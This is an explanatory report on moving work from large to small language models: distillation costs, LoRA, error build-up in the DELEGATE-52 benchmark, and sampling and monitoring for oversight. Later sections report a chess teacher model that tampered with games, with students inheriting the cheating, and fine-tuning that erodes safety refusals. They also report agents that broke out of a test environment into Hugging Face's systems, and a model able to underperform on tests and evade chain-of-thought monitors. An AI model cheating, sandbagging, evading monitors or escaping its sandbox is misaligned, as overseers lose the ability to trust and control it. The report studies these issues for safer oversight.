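The procedure has no separate step for testing the finished model against the large one, and the desk would need one. It could hold back 2,000 of the emails and have a person assign the correct categories, because comparing the small model's answers with Opus's would miss any mistake that both models make. A sample of that size would measure a 3% error rate to within about 0.75 percentage points. That is barely precise enough, because at $2 per error, a gap of just under one percentage point between the two models' error rates would cancel the saving on computing.

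### Distillation and LoRA

In the simplest form of distillation, the small model (the student) learns only from the text that the large one (the teacher) has written. Training minimises this quantity, which *Subliminal Steering* (2026) writes out for a student trained on sampled answers:

> loss = − average of log p_student(teacher's answer | prompt)

Suppose Opus filed an email under "refund" and the student gives that category a probability of 0.6. The loss for this email is −log 0.6, or 0.51. When training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

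The classic form, as *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) describes it, has the student match the teacher's whole set of probabilities:

> loss = − sum over all possible answers of p_teacher(answer) × log p_student(answer)

If the teacher gave "refund" 70%, "delivery" 25% and "complaint" 5%, the student learns that the label for this email was uncertain. An ordinary log contains only the word "refund", so the desk would also have to record the probabilities, which it can do only if the model's seller supplies them.

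Logged answers do save money, because the desk has already paid for them, and ordering 20,000 new ones from the large model would cost $400. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates the computation for training as 6 × the student's parameters × the number of tokens, and for producing the teacher's answers as 2 × the teacher's parameters × the number of tokens. Producing the answers therefore takes more computation than one pass of training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student.

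Training all 8 billion parameters of the student takes a lot of memory, so most of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

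> W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4% as many as W₀ contains. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections, and α sets the correction's strength. The desk can keep one copy of the original model and attach a different small correction, called an adapter, for each job.

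### Trained models against their teachers

Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, comes closest to testing the whole procedure. When a home-care agency has to fill a shift, an agent decides for each caregiver whether to offer it to them, with up to 1,000 such decisions at a time. The teacher was GPT-5.4-nano, itself a small model despite Wang's description of it as a frontier one. Wang trained two sizes of Qwen3 on 11,621 logged decisions. A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model had decided what, and Wang weighted the results to represent the full test set:

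| | Teacher | Untrained 8B | Trained 4B | Trained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to the scheduler | 86.6% | 70.5% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Unusable answers | 0% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Median time per decision | 7.1 s | 14.9 s | 2.6 s | 2.9 s |

The trained 8B model would cost $0.19 to $0.38 per 1,000 decisions, compared with $1.90 to $7.70 for the teacher, depending on how well prompt caching works. The trained 4B model failed because one answer in eight was malformed.

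The 8B model leaned more towards approval than its teacher did. It approved 27.3% of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the teacher, but wrongly rejected only 2.4% of the good ones, compared with 9.8%. These rates work out to about 26 more wrong approvals and 48 fewer wrong rejections per 1,000 decisions. The 8B model is therefore the worse choice if a wrong approval does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, which seems quite possible when the client is frail.

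Wang also reports that the trained student model matched 91.3% of the logged decisions, while the teacher matched only 72.7% when it ran again on 150 of the same prompts. Wang concludes that the student may be more consistent. But if the teacher's second run had been as random as its first, even a perfect student could have matched at most about 84% of the logged decisions, or 88% at the edge of the margin of error. Something else must have differed between the log and the second run. One possible cause is Wang's filter, which removed logged rejections that gave no clear reason, so the remaining decisions were probably easier to predict.

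The scheduler's verdict is better evidence, though it comes from one person. The test also left out 724 of the 1,604 held-back cases because their prompts were too long, and the trained model had not yet made any live decisions.

NVIDIA has published a test of its own. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, replaced the model that sorts questions for an assistant used by NVIDIA's staff. It sends each question to one of seven sources, such as the holiday calendar or the company's policies:

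| Model | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuned | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 94% | not given |

This is the same job as sorting the support desk's mail, and it took only about 410 training examples, far fewer than NVIDIA's rule of thumb. However, the test favours answers that match the 70B model's. Of the 761 questions collected, 729 came from conversations that staff had rated positively, and 32 were corrected errors. If the team accepted the large model's choice for the first group, that model was bound to score about 96%, and the small one got its score mostly by copying it. Shukla and colleagues also trained a model to rephrase questions. It scored 77.5% against the large model's 73.8%, but the test questions were synthetic and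 based on only four real errors.

Other classifiers can be smaller still. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) distilled a trained 3-billion-parameter model into a smaller one from the BERT family. The smaller model processed about 90 texts a second, compared with 2 for the larger one. It scored 0.845 on one dataset, where the larger model scored 0.873, and 0.851 on another, where the larger model scored 0.858.

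A model can score well by relying on a few obvious words. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, compared trained models with commercial ones at recognising posts from an anxiety forum. More than two thirds of these posts contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted such words, the score of a 3B model trained with LoRA fell by 25.4 points, more than that of a simple word-counting program. A commercial model not trained for the task lost 8.6 points. A spin-off model at the support desk could likewise learn to recognise refund disputes by the word "refund", then misfile an email from a customer who writes "you've paid me back for the wrong thing". The desk could test for this by deleting the obvious words from its held-back emails.

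Long or open-ended work remains difficult even for small models built for agents. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports good results on tool use, including in a production system for data analysis, but says that deep research involves more text than its 8B and 30B models can handle.

### Comparing with an untrained small model

*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a trained 350-million-parameter model passed 77.55% of a set of tool-use tests, while ChatGPT passed 26%. ChatGPT had no training on the task, and the version tested is long out of date. The result shows that training helped, but a company choosing today would also want to know how well a current small model does with good instructions. That is the cheapest alternative to training, and reports of large gains from training often leave it out.

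A small model without extra training is the fairer comparison when it can produce usable answers. It needs no training budget, and editing the prompt can change its behaviour. In NVIDIA's test, prompt-tuning alone closed most of the gap, raising the 8B model from 14% to 86%. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) instead puts relevant examples of the teacher's work into the small model's prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this gave 87% success against the teacher's 89%, at 43% of the cost. On AppWorld, which is harder, it raised success from 28% to 55% at 15% of the cost.

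Sometimes the small model is too weak. In a test of 40 agent tasks, *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that switching from a small model to a large one raised the success rate by 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points, depending on the instructions, and added about three cents per task. The large model is therefore worth using if a failed task costs at least 10 to 19 cents. An operator could try to train the small model for such tasks, but there would be much more to gain, and more that could go wrong, than in training it for a sorting job.

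### The break-even point for a spin-off model

Suppose training and testing a spin-off model costs the support desk $3,000, mostly for people's time. On the invented workload, each call to it costs $0.001 and replaces a large-model call at $0.02:

> break-even number of calls = $3,000 / ($0.02 − $0.001) ≈ 158,000

At 100,000 requests a month, that takes 1.6 months. The answer depends heavily on what the desk would otherwise use:

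| Model that the spin-off replaces | Calls needed to recover $3,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 158,000 | 1.6 months |
| Large model with prompt caching | 316,000 | 3.2 months |
| Untrained small model at $0.001 | Never, on computing costs alone | |

In the last case, training saves money only by preventing errors. At $2 per error, it has to prevent 1,500 to recover the $3,000. That would take less than a month if the untrained model gets two more emails in a hundred wrong than the trained one, and over a year if it gets one more in a thousand wrong.

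Monthly retraining at the same price would lose $1,100 a month, because the desk would spend $3,000 on it and save only $1,900 on computing. Later rounds may cost less because the software already exists, but a person still has to check new test emails, and each monthly round would have to cost less than $1,900 to save money.

Removing instructions from the prompt can also create a need for retraining. A spin-off model that has learned from thousands of examples may no longer need the instructions that make up much of a prompt, so its prompts become shorter and cheaper. But when the returns policy changes, the desk has to retrain the model instead of just editing a paragraph. Wang therefore recommends perfecting the behaviour through prompts first and training only when it has settled. An early version of the scheduling agent approved only 2 of 49 caregivers, and a model trained on its decisions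 would have learned to reject nearly everyone. Changing one line of the prompt raised the number approved to 40.

Wang's costs also apply only if the machine is always busy. If the desk rents a chip around the clock for $540 a month, the figure used earlier for a router, its saving falls to $1,460 a month and it breaks even after just over two months. NVIDIA's staff assistant has a smaller workload, about 2,000 questions a week, so at the support desk's prices it would need about a year and a half to recover $3,000. The faster answers may have been a better reason than the savings for NVIDIA to train a model.

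### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person who reads the training data can find mistakes that a student would copy from its teacher. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can also pick up traits that no reader would notice in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, describe the design:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, for example cats.
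2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything else.
3. A student trains on the numbers, without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats far more often than before, sometimes with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" It is still unclear why this happens. One proposal is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and that adjusting the student's weights to produce those numbers also shifts the student's preference.

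The trait passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the same model before further training. It did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states the same condition and adds that traits can also pass through code and written-out reasoning. A support desk that trains Qwen on Claude's answers should therefore avoid this effect, though Qwen can still copy ordinary errors. A company that customises an open model and then trains a fresh copy of the original on the customised model's answers meets the condition.

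In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more worrying than a fondness for cats. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on that teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from a normal teacher, or from one altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

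Both of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than a log of its answers. But plain text can be enough. A student trained on a letter-counting expert's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while one trained on the ordinary model's answers did not improve. A harder skill, predicting the output of a small random network, did not transfer through text.

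The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Steering*, the instruction method worked on only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at a middling LoRA rank and disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A student trained to prefer wolves under one prompt mentioned them in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and 0.9% under a different one. This dependence makes accidental transfer less likely, but a test under the wrong prompt could miss a trait that appears in daily use.

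The simplest precaution is to choose a student from a different base model. Another is to train all the weights, which takes more compute. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method called STIFLE, which finds and blocks a transferred trait even if nobody knows in advance what it is. The experiments covered a single 7B model at one LoRA rank. The method also assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, which isn't true of the teacher that answers in French only when it sees a woman's name.

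### Weakened safety training

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusal of harmful requests, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this, along with others in which fine-tuned models flattered users more or admitted less often that they didn't know something. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly in general.

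One explanation, from research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the model's parameters, so further training can easily disturb it.

How much this matters depends on the job. A model that sorts emails returns one of a dozen categories, and a few lines of code can reject anything else. A model that writes replies to customers could do far more harm. The desk could give it the same set of harmful requests before and after training and compare the answers. These tests are costly to repeat for every specialised model and every round of retraining, and a company with twenty such models may be tempted to skip some tests. Modifying a model can also create legal duties.

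Yoshida and colleagues tried to reduce the work of checking by having the model describe its own changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how each one's responses to 1,523 safety prompts differed from those of its base model. They then trained an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe such differences. The adapter also worked on models and types of risk that were not in its training data. They present these descriptions as a first check before full testing, which seems right because a model that has become less reliable may also describe itself inaccurately.

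The damage is harder to repair than to find. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), researchers gave a damaged model further training on harmless examples. On one picture, the model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 95 to 55, but it still described the person using judgemental stereotypes. If the desk trained its model with LoRA, it can detach the adapter to restore the original refusals, but this also removes what the model learned for its job.

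## DELEGATE-52 and errors that build up in delegated work

When a model keeps a refund log or a set of accounts, it edits the same file repeatedly, so a mistake in one edit becomes part of the input for the next. Misfiling one email, by contrast, does not affect the next one.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research measured how much damage builds up this way. They ran 19 models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes and crystallography files.

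### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A model gets the ledger and an instruction to split it into files by expense category. In a new session, the same model gets those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. If it does both edits perfectly, the result is the original ledger. A program can therefore measure the damage by comparing the result with the original, and nobody has to write a reference answer or read each version.

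A full workflow has ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, each starting from the result of the last. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs were repeated. Laban told VentureBeat that the models don't know whether they are making an edit or reversing one. Other edits to the ledger include converting the amounts to euros and changing the file format. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant material, such as Hack Club's reimbursement policy.

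DELEGATE-52 has a program for each kind of document that extracts the content and scores how much of it matches the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but writing 800 g does. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

A model could inflate its score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts. About one edit in six was only a partial attempt, which is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

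### Large and small models over 20 edits

These are the average scores for the three strongest models and for three sizes of GPT-5:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3% | 55.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

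The paper's headline figure, a loss of 25%, is the average for the top three. Across all 19 models, the average loss was 50%.

GPT-5 Mini finished only three points behind GPT-5. Handing a long editing job from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Mini would have reduced quality only slightly, mainly because GPT-5 was also bad at the job. GPT-5 Nano was useless even for a single round trip, so an operator can't assume that a developer's smallest model is only slightly worse than the next one up.

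A company that chooses a small model after testing it on only one or two edits could also easily choose the wrong one. Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1% after two edits, almost the same as GPT-5, but only 64.1% after 20.

### What the arithmetic of repeated steps predicts

Suppose each step in a task succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, so that a failure in one step makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every step succeeds is then the product of the individual chances:

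> chance that all n steps succeed = 0.99ⁿ

For 20 steps this gives an 82% chance of no failure, and for 100 steps 37%. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which uses the general form of this formula for chains of agents, calls independence an idealisation. It also notes that, even without independence, the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. For 20 steps that limit is 20%, close to the 18% from the formula, but for 100 steps it is an uninformative 100%.

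DELEGATE-52's scores aren't directly comparable with these percentages, because they measure how much of a document survives, not how often a whole workflow succeeds. A closer match is the share of workflows that suffered at least one "critical error", which Laban and colleagues define as a loss of ten points or more in one round trip. The middle column shows what the rate in the first round trip would lead to if errors were independent and equally likely each time:

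| Model | Critical error in first round trip | Expected within ten | Measured within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 80% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 23.5% | 93% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.8% | almost 100% | 97.2% |

Every model did better than the formula predicts, most likely because errors cluster in difficult documents while easy ones stay intact through many edits. If so, knowing which documents a model can handle would be more useful to an operator than knowing its average error rate.

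Part of the difference may come from the test, because repeating an edit does less damage than making a new one. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, but 66.9% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues suspect that using ten different pairs for every document would have caused more damage than they measured.

The damage slows but doesn't stop. When the workflow was extended to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%, with about two thirds of that loss in the first 20 edits.

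### Few errors, but large ones

Critical errors caused between 81% and 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. The stronger models made fewer of them and made them later.

The average can therefore be far from the result for almost every document. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 19% on average, but 62% of its workflows had no critical error. In the other 38%, critical errors removed about 50 points per workflow, judging from the averages in the paper. A company using it for accounts would mostly get nearly intact ledgers, but sometimes a badly damaged one.

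Large errors can be hard to see. With GPT-5 Nano and the older GPT-4o, 70% to 73% of the loss was missing content. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, only 22% to 27% was missing, and the rest was still there but wrong. A script that counts ledger entries would detect missing entries but could overlook incorrect ones. The small model's mistakes may therefore be easier to catch, though the models differed much less when Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures instead of counting entries.

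### Which documents survived

Models preserved Python code far better than any other kind of document. It was the only kind on which most models (17 of 19) still scored at least 98% after 20 edits, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model "ready". Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level on only 11 of the 52 kinds.

Models did worse on recipes, fiction, earnings statements and music notation. Repetitive documents with many numbers and symbols were generally damaged less than prose with a varied vocabulary. Splitting, merging and classifying, as in the ledger example, did slightly more damage than local changes to the text.

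GPT-5.4 did much worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, it had kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% in those of about 10,000. The gap was only seven points after two edits. Removing the irrelevant files from the main test raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Both results support giving a model short pieces and only what it needs, as MinionS does, at least when the job can be split that way.

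### Tools and Python

In the main test, a model had to write out the whole edited document, so it could alter any line. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. A program can move ledger entries without retyping them, but all four models did worse with the tools, by an average of six points. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

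GPT-4.1 used Python for about 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. Otherwise, the models mostly rewrote the files. They also read two to five times as much input as they did without tools. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs on the fly for so many kinds of file. He recommends narrow tools instead, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

In the Hacker News thread about the paper, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Willison criticized this experiment because the file tools could only read or write a whole file, so using them involved the same copying with an extra step. Coding agents normally have commands to replace or insert a short passage. Another commenter, who builds coding agents, doubted that such commands are more accurate than rewriting the whole file.

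Willison's criticism seems right, within limits. The experiment shows that adding general-purpose tools isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about an agent with good editing commands. Laban and colleagues had themselves described their set-up as basic. Targeted commands would help most with edits that leave nearly all of the text unchanged, and less with converting every amount in a ledger to euros.

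### How far the results apply

The workflows are artificial. Real companies don't split a ledger and merge it again ten times, and someone would probably notice a ruined ledger before the twentieth edit. The method also requires reversible edits, so it excludes jobs such as shortening a report or improving its style. It can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage. The study also had no human comparison, though people would surely make mistakes over 20 edits too.

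In other respects, real work may be harder than DELEGATE-52, where the instructions were complete and precise, the documents were short, and each edit started in a fresh session.

Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of whether a system completes its task or satisfies its user. It adds that checks, specialised tools and human oversight can reduce the damage in commercial systems. Microsoft sells such systems, and the note doesn't measure how much these precautions help. It repeats the main finding, with losses of 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python.

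*DocOps* (2026) offers some independent support. It tested agents on documents in their original file formats and found that they did substantially worse when a task required tracking more steps and preserving the document's structure. It is a different test, so it can't confirm the percentages.

Those percentages probably understate how well the best models now on sale would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5. Scores had risen quickly before that, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o. Laban expects models to reach top scores on DELEGATE-52 soon if this pace continues. Microsoft's note gives no results for newer models.

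The figures for weaker models may stay relevant longer, because delegated work goes to cheap models. A support desk that wanted Haiku 5.5 to maintain its refund log would have to run its own test. According to Laban, such a test requires a set of reversible edits, a program that extracts the file's content, and a way to compare two versions. His team adapted existing software to extract the content for 30 of its 52 kinds of document.

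### A large model checking small ones

DELEGATE-52 used one model for all 20 edits in a workflow, and no other model checked the result. So it doesn't show how much damage would remain if a large model reviewed a small one's edits.

The formula for repeated steps shows what such a review could achieve. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* extends it to a checker that catches some of the errors:

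> success per step = 1 − (chance of an error × share of errors the checker misses)

If a step fails 1% of the time and the checker catches 80% of the failures, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.8%. A 20-step task then finishes without an error 96% of the time instead of 82%, and a 100-step task 82% of the time instead of 37%. This assumes that every error the checker finds is corrected.

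It is doubtful that a large model would catch 80%. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched the originals. When the two were of similar length, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked much like the originals. A checker that had to list specific differences might do better than one that gave an overall rating. Anthropic has also found that models tend to rate model-written text leniently, but that a separate evaluator is much easier to make stricter than the model that did the work.

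After a ledger is split, a script could confirm that the number of entries and the total amount haven't changed. That would catch missing entries and most altered amounts, but not an entry in the wrong category.

Since a single edit can ruin a document, the system should run the check after every edit and keep the previous version. *PatchWrite* (2026) does this for scientific manuscripts. The model may make only a small change, a program tests the result, and the system restores the last good version if the test fails. The experiments covered one model and a small set of short articles, and they don't show whether the method works for other kinds of document.

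Having a large model check a small model's work saves more on edits than on support replies, because the small model writes so much of the output, which is the expensive part. At the list prices used earlier, and without hidden reasoning, rewriting a 4,000-token ledger costs $0.096 on Opus 5.5 and $0.0024 on Haiku 5.5. Having Opus compare the old and new versions costs about $0.033. Haiku with a check by Opus costs about $0.035 per edit, a little over a third of the price of Opus alone.

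If Opus redoes every edit it rejects, the arrangement saves money as long as it rejects fewer than about 63%. Assuming edits and reversals are equally risky, the first round-trip results imply critical errors in about 13% of edits for GPT-5 Mini and 57% for GPT-5 Nano. A model like Mini would be well below the 63% limit, but one like Nano would be so close to it that delegating would save almost nothing. The saving is worthwhile only if Opus detects the bad edits, and any it misses stay in the file that Haiku edits next.

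## What can be inspected when most work runs below the large model

A large model that checks a small one's edits will miss some of the damage, so a person still has to review the work from time to time. How much that person can see depends on how the support desk delegated the work.

### What each form of delegation leaves behind

| Form | Record | What a person can check | What the record leaves out |
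|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Log of its choices | Which model handled each request, and at what cost | Whether another model would have done better |
| Script | Readable code, plus any inputs and outputs the desk stores | Every step | Any reasoning about the individual case |
| Spin-off model | Weights and training data | Its answers to test emails | Why it gave an answer |
| Subagent | Full transcript | What it read, did and reported | Little, but the model that called it may see only the report |

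According to NVIDIA, Switchyard's server records the selected model, the reason for the choice, token use, response time and the outcome of the call. With such a log, the desk could quickly see that a new judge model had started sending nearly everything to the large model. The log is less useful for finding bad choices, because a wrong reply from the small model looks there like any other fast, cheap call. The desk still has to send a sample of requests to both models to find those.

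A script is the easiest of the four to inspect, because a person can read it before it runs and the same input gives the same output. If the desk stores the inputs, it can rerun a bad case and find the line that caused the error. But a script's output doesn't include comments on the individual case, such as a note that the expected date has already passed.

A small model trained from a larger one has a job narrow enough to test, even though nobody can understand it by reading its eight billion parameters. For example, a support desk that trains a model to sort email can hold back 2,000 labelled emails and count how often the model confuses each category with each of the others. The count might show that the model files 6% of refund disputes under "delivery", which a single accuracy figure would hide. The test would probably not reveal a trait inherited from the larger model that appears only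 with unusual inputs.

A subagent usually leaves the fullest record. In the refund case, the subagent's transcript still contains the clerk's promise, which the summary left out. A person who reads only the large model's conversation won't find it, so the desk should store both transcripts under one case number.

At four characters per token, 100,000 requests of 3,400 tokens take up only about 1.4 gigabytes a month, so the main expense is reading the requests rather than storing them.

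### Reading one request in a hundred

Suppose a clerk reads a random 1% of the desk's 100,000 monthly requests. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty request is approximately

> 1 − (1 − share read)^(number of faulty requests)

With 50 faulty requests, this gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. The clerk also has to recognise the fault, which is hard if a reply contains a plausible but wrong date. The last column assumes that the clerk recognises only half of the faults:

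| Faulty requests in the month | Chance of at least one in the sample | Chance that the clerk notices one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 77.8% |

A month without any findings is weak evidence that the work is going well. Even a clerk who recognises every fault they come across can conclude only that there were probably fewer than about 300 faults that month.

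At one minute per request and $24 an hour, reading 1,000 requests costs $400, about a fifth of the $1,900 that the desk can save at most by delegating. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 faulty requests, the clerk would have to read about 5,800, which would cost around $2,300, more than the desk would save.

The desk can still use a 1% sample if its mistakes are cheap. A recurring fault will happen about 100 times, on average, before one case appears in the sample. Those errors would cost $200 at $2 each, but $33,300 at the $333 that Zellinger and Thomson estimated for a diagnostic error, so a clinic would have to read a much larger share of its cases.

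The clerk should also sample whole cases instead of single calls. Suppose one subagent reports which parcel came back and another issues the refund. If the second refunds the wrong parcel, each call may look reasonable by itself, and a 1% sample of single calls has a one in 10,000 chance of including both.

### Faults tied to rare inputs

Reading a random sample works worst for faults that appear only with unusual inputs. Suppose 200 emails a month concern two parcels, and the small model gets 50 of them wrong. A 1% sample would include only two of the 200 on average. Reading all 200 would take the clerk a little over three hours, cost $80 and reveal all 50 errors. A simple filter for emails with two order numbers would find many of these two-parcel emails.

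But somebody has to suspect that emails about two parcels are a problem before checking them, and nobody would have thought to check whether a model answers in French when a prompt contains a woman's name. The desk can look for unsuspected problems by reading the emails that least resemble the training data, those on which two models disagree, and those from customers who wrote again soon after getting a reply. The last group is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on a model's assessment of its own work, though it leaves out customers who believed a wrong answer.

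Testing before launch has the same weakness. If five emails in 100,000 trigger a fault, a random test set of 2,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing even one.

### Automated monitors

An automated monitor can read every request, which human reviewers would not have time to do. OpenAI published figures for one such monitor alongside GPT-5. It read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning written before an answer, and flagged answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions as deceptive. On an internal dataset, about 81% of the flagged conversations were deceptive, and the monitor caught about 84% of all the deceptive ones.

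Suppose a monitor at the support desk also catches 84% of the faults and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good replies. With 50 faulty requests, it raises 42 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. Reading them all takes nine hours and costs about $217, roughly half the cost of reading the random sample. That sample would contain an average of 0.5 faulty requests. At Haiku 5.5's list price, running the monitor would add about $37 a month, not counting hidden reasoning.

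The result depends heavily on how many false alarms there are. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of good replies, the clerk must read about 5,000 requests, and the cost rises to around $2,000. OpenAI's 81% figure is little help in predicting the number of false alarms, because the figure depends on how common deception was in the test data, which OpenAI doesn't report. Where faults are rare, false alarms make up a much larger share of all alarms.

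A monitor can also miss the same kind of fault every time. If it runs on the small model that wrote the replies, it may well misread the same emails. A monitor for deception isn't designed to flag an honest reply with the wrong date. The desk's staff therefore need to read some of the unflagged replies too.

In tests that OpenAI added to GPT-5's system card in April 2026, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. But switching off reasoning is one of the easiest ways to make routine work cheaper. Doing so matters little for a mail sorter, because anyone can compare the category it chose with the email. For an agent that issues refunds, the written reasoning may be worth paying for.

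### How far developers monitor this work

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

In August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* set a goal to monitor the chain of thought in every workload where a model is connected to tools. Until then, the company had concentrated on its own staff's use of coding agents. It now also monitors training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour, and they are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

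Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep doubts that this will provide much protection. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that finding a fault in one agent's record is different from raising an alarm in time across millions of records. With a million records a day and a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, staff would have to deal with 1,000 false alarms a day. OpenAI has not published its false-alarm rate for this system.

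In September, OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' use of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external work in which Astra uses tools, at "significant compute cost".

Much delegated work falls outside these commitments. A small model that sorts emails or writes summaries may use no tools. The September announcement concerns Astra and includes no such commitment for cheaper models. If the desk runs a spin-off model or a script on its own machine, OpenAI can't see that work, so any monitoring is up to the desk.

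The same safety overview reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the overall change as a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

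OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Flags would also fall if misbehaviour had become harder to spot, so this figure is weaker evidence than tests that measure the behaviour directly. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

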